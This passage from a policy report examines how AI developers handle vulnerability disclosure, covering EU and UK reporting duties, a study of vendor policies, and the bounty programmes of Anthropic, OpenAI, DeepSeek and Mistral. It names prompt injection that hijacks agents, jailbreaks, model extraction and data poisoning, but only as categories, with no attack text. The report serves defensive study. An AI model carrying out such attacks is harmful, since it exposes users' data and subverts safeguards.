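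Where a company sells matters more than where it is based. If the London company also offered its assistant in Berlin, it would have to meet the same 24-hour deadline as its German competitor. Without an office in the EU, it would report in the country of its authorised representative there. If it had no representative, it would report in its importer's country, or in its distributor's if it had no importer either. If it had none of these, it would report in the country with most of its users.

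In London and Singapore, the reports that companies must make to a public body are about personal data. If the stolen contracts contained only trade secrets, the companies there might not have to tell any authority, although the attack would be just as serious for their customers.

### The arguments over compulsory notice

Supporters of early notice can point out that the attackers already know about the flaw, so keeping it from the authorities does little to protect users, though it may protect the developer's reputation. An agency that receives several reports can also see that they have one cause. In the three-city case, each company might think the attack was specific to its own product, when the weakness was in the model all three used.

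A company deciding for itself whether to report also has reasons to wait. Reporting embarrasses the company, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and their customers. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage because competitors have to report too.

Opponents mainly worry about what happens to the information. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of cyber security specialists signed an open letter against compulsory reporting of unpatched flaws. They warned that a collection of such reports would attract attackers, and that governments might use the flaws for spying. The concern about spying has some basis. ETSI's survey of the disclosure ecosystem cites the British and American "equities" processes, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. A government can't hide a flaw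 from the developer that reported it, but could still use it until customers have installed a fix.

ETSI also lists China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited them. The state therefore learns early about many flaws that attackers haven't found. The EU's trigger is much narrower, and its early warning needs little technical detail, so a company can meet the 24-hour deadline without sending a working attack.

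That reassurance is somewhat weaker for AI systems, because a leaked report about a planted instruction could stay useful to attackers for months. Developers should therefore leave the exact prompt out of a report unless the agency needs it to warn others.

Compulsory reporting may also discourage companies from looking for attacks. The EU's deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation, and a company that keeps few logs is less likely to notice it. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem and may encourage people to speak more openly. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a product security company, told The IT Nerd that companies that pool threat data can learn from attacks on others and defend themselves before becoming targets. He also called short-term renewals of the 2015 Act counterproductive.

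Requiring developers to notify the authorities seems justified once attackers are using a flaw, because by then delay mostly harms other users. The case is much weaker when only the finder and the developer know about the flaw. Reporting it would increase the number of people who could leak it, and the developer can still ask a coordinator for help if other companies need to be contacted.

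## Do AI developers do what the documents ask?

Many AI developers give outsiders no way to report a flaw. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 vendors it examined (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws.

### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for corporate buyers. They did this to avoid companies that advertise AI but offer very little of it. The sample includes the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Huawei. The results may not apply to small businesses that add someone else's chatbot to their websites, although the UK Code covers those businesses too.

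For each vendor, the researchers searched security.txt files, the web, and platforms such as HackerOne that host bug bounty programmes, which pay people for valid reports. They then checked the company's own site. They collected 168 policy documents and sorted the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour.

They then divided the passages about AI into 422 short units and coded each by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them coded the rest alone, so most of the coding depends on one person's judgement, though the agreement between the two suggests that the categories were clear.

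### What the vendors publish

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty programme, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 vendors offered only an email address or a similar channel. An address alone would hardly count as a policy under provision 6.4 of the UK Code, so at most about 56% of the vendors had published what the Code asks for. But Piao and colleagues weren't testing compliance with the Code, and many of these vendors may never have claimed to follow it.

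Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Those platforms may be harder for outsiders to attack than a public chatbot, which would make the gap less dangerous than it looks.

Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete. Two-thirds of them included a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. Companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to write a complete policy, so adding a paragraph about AI probably doesn't itself improve the rest of a policy.

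### Which AI flaws the vendors accept

Vendors are most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that would also count as security problems in ordinary software. Researchers counted how often vendors' disclosure policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
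| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers, and a flaw that a policy doesn't mention may still be in scope. Still, the difference between model extraction and jailbreaking is striking. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of extraction because extraction threatens their own intellectual property.

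Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable impact on security, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five excluded findings that could not be reproduced consistently, a hard standard to meet when a system's answers vary. Google also rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is reasonable when a chatbot is rude to the user who provoked it, but it is a weak reason to reject a report about instructions for making a dangerous chemical, which could harm people outside the session.

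### How the policies compare with research and incidents

Vendors were slow to add some well-known attacks to the scope of their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor placed extraction in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers date one policy on prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to 2020. That date is doubtful, since prompt injection became widely discussed only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the researchers give the month as March in one place and June in another.

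The researchers also compared the policies with 359 academic papers on AI security and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked about 320 of the database's 1,130 incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Vendors and academics focused more on technical attacks.

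The comparison shows that someone who finds one of the more commonly reported kinds of AI failure will usually have trouble finding a disclosure policy that covers it. This mismatch does not prove that vendors have the wrong priorities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and a false claim by a chatbot is easier to report on than a prompt injection flaw that a company quietly fixed. The academic papers came from four security conferences, which focus mainly on technical attacks.

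### What reading a policy cannot show

A company may behave better than its policy suggests. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws. Other companies run private programmes that only invited researchers can see. The 96 vendors with no channel may include a few whose contact details the study missed, though an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

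A company may also behave worse than its policy suggests. Piao and colleagues didn't send any reports, so their study can't show how many vendors reply on time or fix what they receive, or whether a company has "implemented" its policy, as the UK Code requires. They cite an earlier case in which researchers told several companies about an attack on their language products. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not released fixes at that time.

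### Four developers compared

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral, from France, have released models that anyone can download.

Much of the information on DeepSeek and Mistral comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual ranking that scored 13 AI companies on how open they are about their work. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral submitted its own report, so the researchers gathered public information on both, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the results in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and *Mistral Transparency Report*. Both reports cover 2025, and the companies may have changed their terms since.

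| | Official texts | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact route | Published policy (UK Code) | HackerOne form | Bug bounty, encrypted form for incidents | Email address | Address for certain customers |
| Testing | Consent (2023 Guidelines) | Allowed within limits | Allowed under bounty rules | Banned without permission | Banned |
| First reply | No deadline | Three business days | Aims for three business days | None found | None found |
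| Jailbreaks | Unclear | Separate email address and programme | Separate channels and invited testers | Not an "architectural-level vulnerability" | Bypassing safeguards banned |
| Advisories | "When needed" (2023 Guidelines) | No promise in bounty policy | Public list of CVEs with advisories | No policy found | At least one in 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI easily meet the publishing requirement in provision 6.4. Anthropic also has a security.txt file with a link to its policy and an expiry date, as the NCSC recommends. Both companies aim to send a first reply within three days, which is within the range that CISA and its partners suggested in July 2026. Neither policy sets a deadline for a fix.

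In the May 2026 version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic lets researchers test with their own accounts but tells them not to use tools that generate heavy traffic or to exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. But Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith, so researchers can't be completely sure in advance that they'll be protected.

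Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. It sets no date after which they can publish anyway, so an unfixed flaw could stay secret indefinitely. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, which would help someone whose attack works on several chatbots. It is less clear whether a researcher could warn a bank whose chatbot runs on Anthropic's model, because the bank is a third party and the flaw is the same one, not a similar one.

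OpenAI has the most detailed rules on advisories. It publishes a list of CVE numbers, with links to the advisories, for flaws in software it distributes. But it generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, where users have nothing to install. A business that uses ChatGPT through a website might therefore never see a public record of a flaw that exposed its data. The policy also excludes flaws found through OpenAI's normal internal security work, while CISA and its partners want suppliers to publish records even for flaws they find themselves.

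DeepSeek's website has a "report a vulnerability" button that gives an email address, but Stanford CRFM found no policy explaining what happens after a report. DeepSeek's terms banned people from probing its systems for flaws without permission, so anyone who reported a flaw they found that way would be admitting to a breach. The ban applies to DeepSeek's services. Researchers can still attack a copy of its R1 model on their own computers, because the company releases it under the permissive MIT licence.

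DeepSeek does answer some reports. CERT/CC contacted it on 6 March 2025 about a reported jailbreak, and Cullen's CERT/CC notice reproduces its reply, dated three weeks later. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, said the system prompt that the finder had apparently extracted was a hallucination, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

Mistral's 2025 terms banned any vulnerability testing of its products, although the 2023 Guidelines ask developers to consent to it. Stanford CRFM still gave Mistral full marks for its disclosure policy and safe harbour, because the index gives credit for a clear position, even a refusal. DeepSeek scored zero on both. Buyers who use these scores to choose a supplier will also need the explanations beside them.

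Mistral publishes useful advisories. In March 2026, it described a flaw that could let an attacker reach files through its AI Studio product (Mistral, 2026). The notice lists a severity score of 7.0, the type of weakness, the affected versions and the updates that fix it. This is most of what the 2023 Guidelines seem to recommend for a bulletin, although the notice identifies the flaw by Mistral's own reference number.

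### Model flaws in separate programmes

Both American companies exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Anthropic takes reports of them by email and has also paid for some. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later programme, which asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks in safeguards the company had not yet released. HackerOne helped run both.

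By contrast, in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws. It accepts prompt injections, like the malicious email in the earlier example, that hijack a user's AI agent or leak the user's data, if they work at least half the time.

That threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email works only 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, sending ten gives an attacker about an 89% chance of at least one success. A finder could still try OpenAI's security programme, since the company may move reports between the two programmes.

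OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company invites selected researchers to look for particular kinds. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt and finding. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for most flaws, because the prompt itself could be dangerous. But an agreement this broad may also keep finders from warning other developers, the problem Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised.

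### Did the guidelines change anything?

Companies began mentioning AI in their policies much more often around the time the guidelines appeared. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to trace 205 AI-related changes. Three vendors made such changes in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

Most of the increase came after the Guidelines were published in November 2023. But it also followed the release of ChatGPT, which led many more companies to offer AI products and gave more people a reason to attack them. OpenAI had already launched its bug bounty programme in April 2023, with rules for testing and an aim of letting finders publish within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Developers' existing practices may even have shaped the Guidelines, since OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to them.

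Some companies credit other agreements when they explain their policies. Anthropic linked its 2024 bounty for model flaws to commitments it had signed alongside other AI companies. It had also signed the White House's voluntary commitments, which, according to Axios, include a pledge to make it easier for third parties to report flaws in AI systems. Three of the vendors that Piao and colleagues rated as most supportive of reports about AI cite frameworks such as these commitments and the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

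Better evidence would be a company that cited the UK Code or EN 304 223 as its reason for publishing its first disclosure policy, or a public tender that required such a policy. DSIT's survey of businesses doesn't provide this evidence because it measured what customers asked of AI suppliers, not what the suppliers did.

Even a list of companies that follow the Code wouldn't by itself show that the Code had changed their behavior. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed a separate EU code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies. Signing may have made them more open, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how each company's policy changed after it signed with changes at similar companies that didn't sign.

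### Reports that AI helps to write

AI tools have also made disclosure channels harder to run, as participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum reported. These tools let people find real flaws faster, but they let someone with little expertise send a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

Some companies have changed their rules in response. Anthropic requires finders to check each flaw and include a working demonstration, and it may close reports from AI or automated scanners that are false or merely theoretical. Two of the vendors studied by Piao and colleagues address researchers' use of AI, for example by asking them to disclose that they used it to write a report.

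Requiring a demonstration is probably the more useful rule. Staff can run a demonstration to see whether it works, but they can't easily tell whether AI wrote a report, and a true report is useful either way. The rule disadvantages people who notice something wrong but lack the skill to prove it. The bank's customer who sees a stranger's balance might be one of them, so a company that serves the public also needs a simpler way for its users to report problems.

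The developers of these tools now also report vulnerabilities to other companies. OpenAI published a policy for this in June 2025 and explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that AI agents find in open-source and commercial software.

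Anthropic goes further in its policy for the vulnerability reports it sends. It aims to have people review them, to suggest fixes where it can, and to send them no faster than the software's maintainers can handle. The pace matters most to volunteers who maintain free software, since even accurate reports can overwhelm them.

The official advice on handling incoming reports only partly fits this situation. The separate reporting channel that CISA and its partners recommend doesn't reduce the number of reports, and a reply within two or three business days is harder to promise when that number can jump without warning. A small developer could acknowledge every report automatically and reserve its staff for those with a working demonstration. It can't count on senders to limit how many reports they send, because Anthropic's promise covers only its own reports, not those of others who use its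 models.
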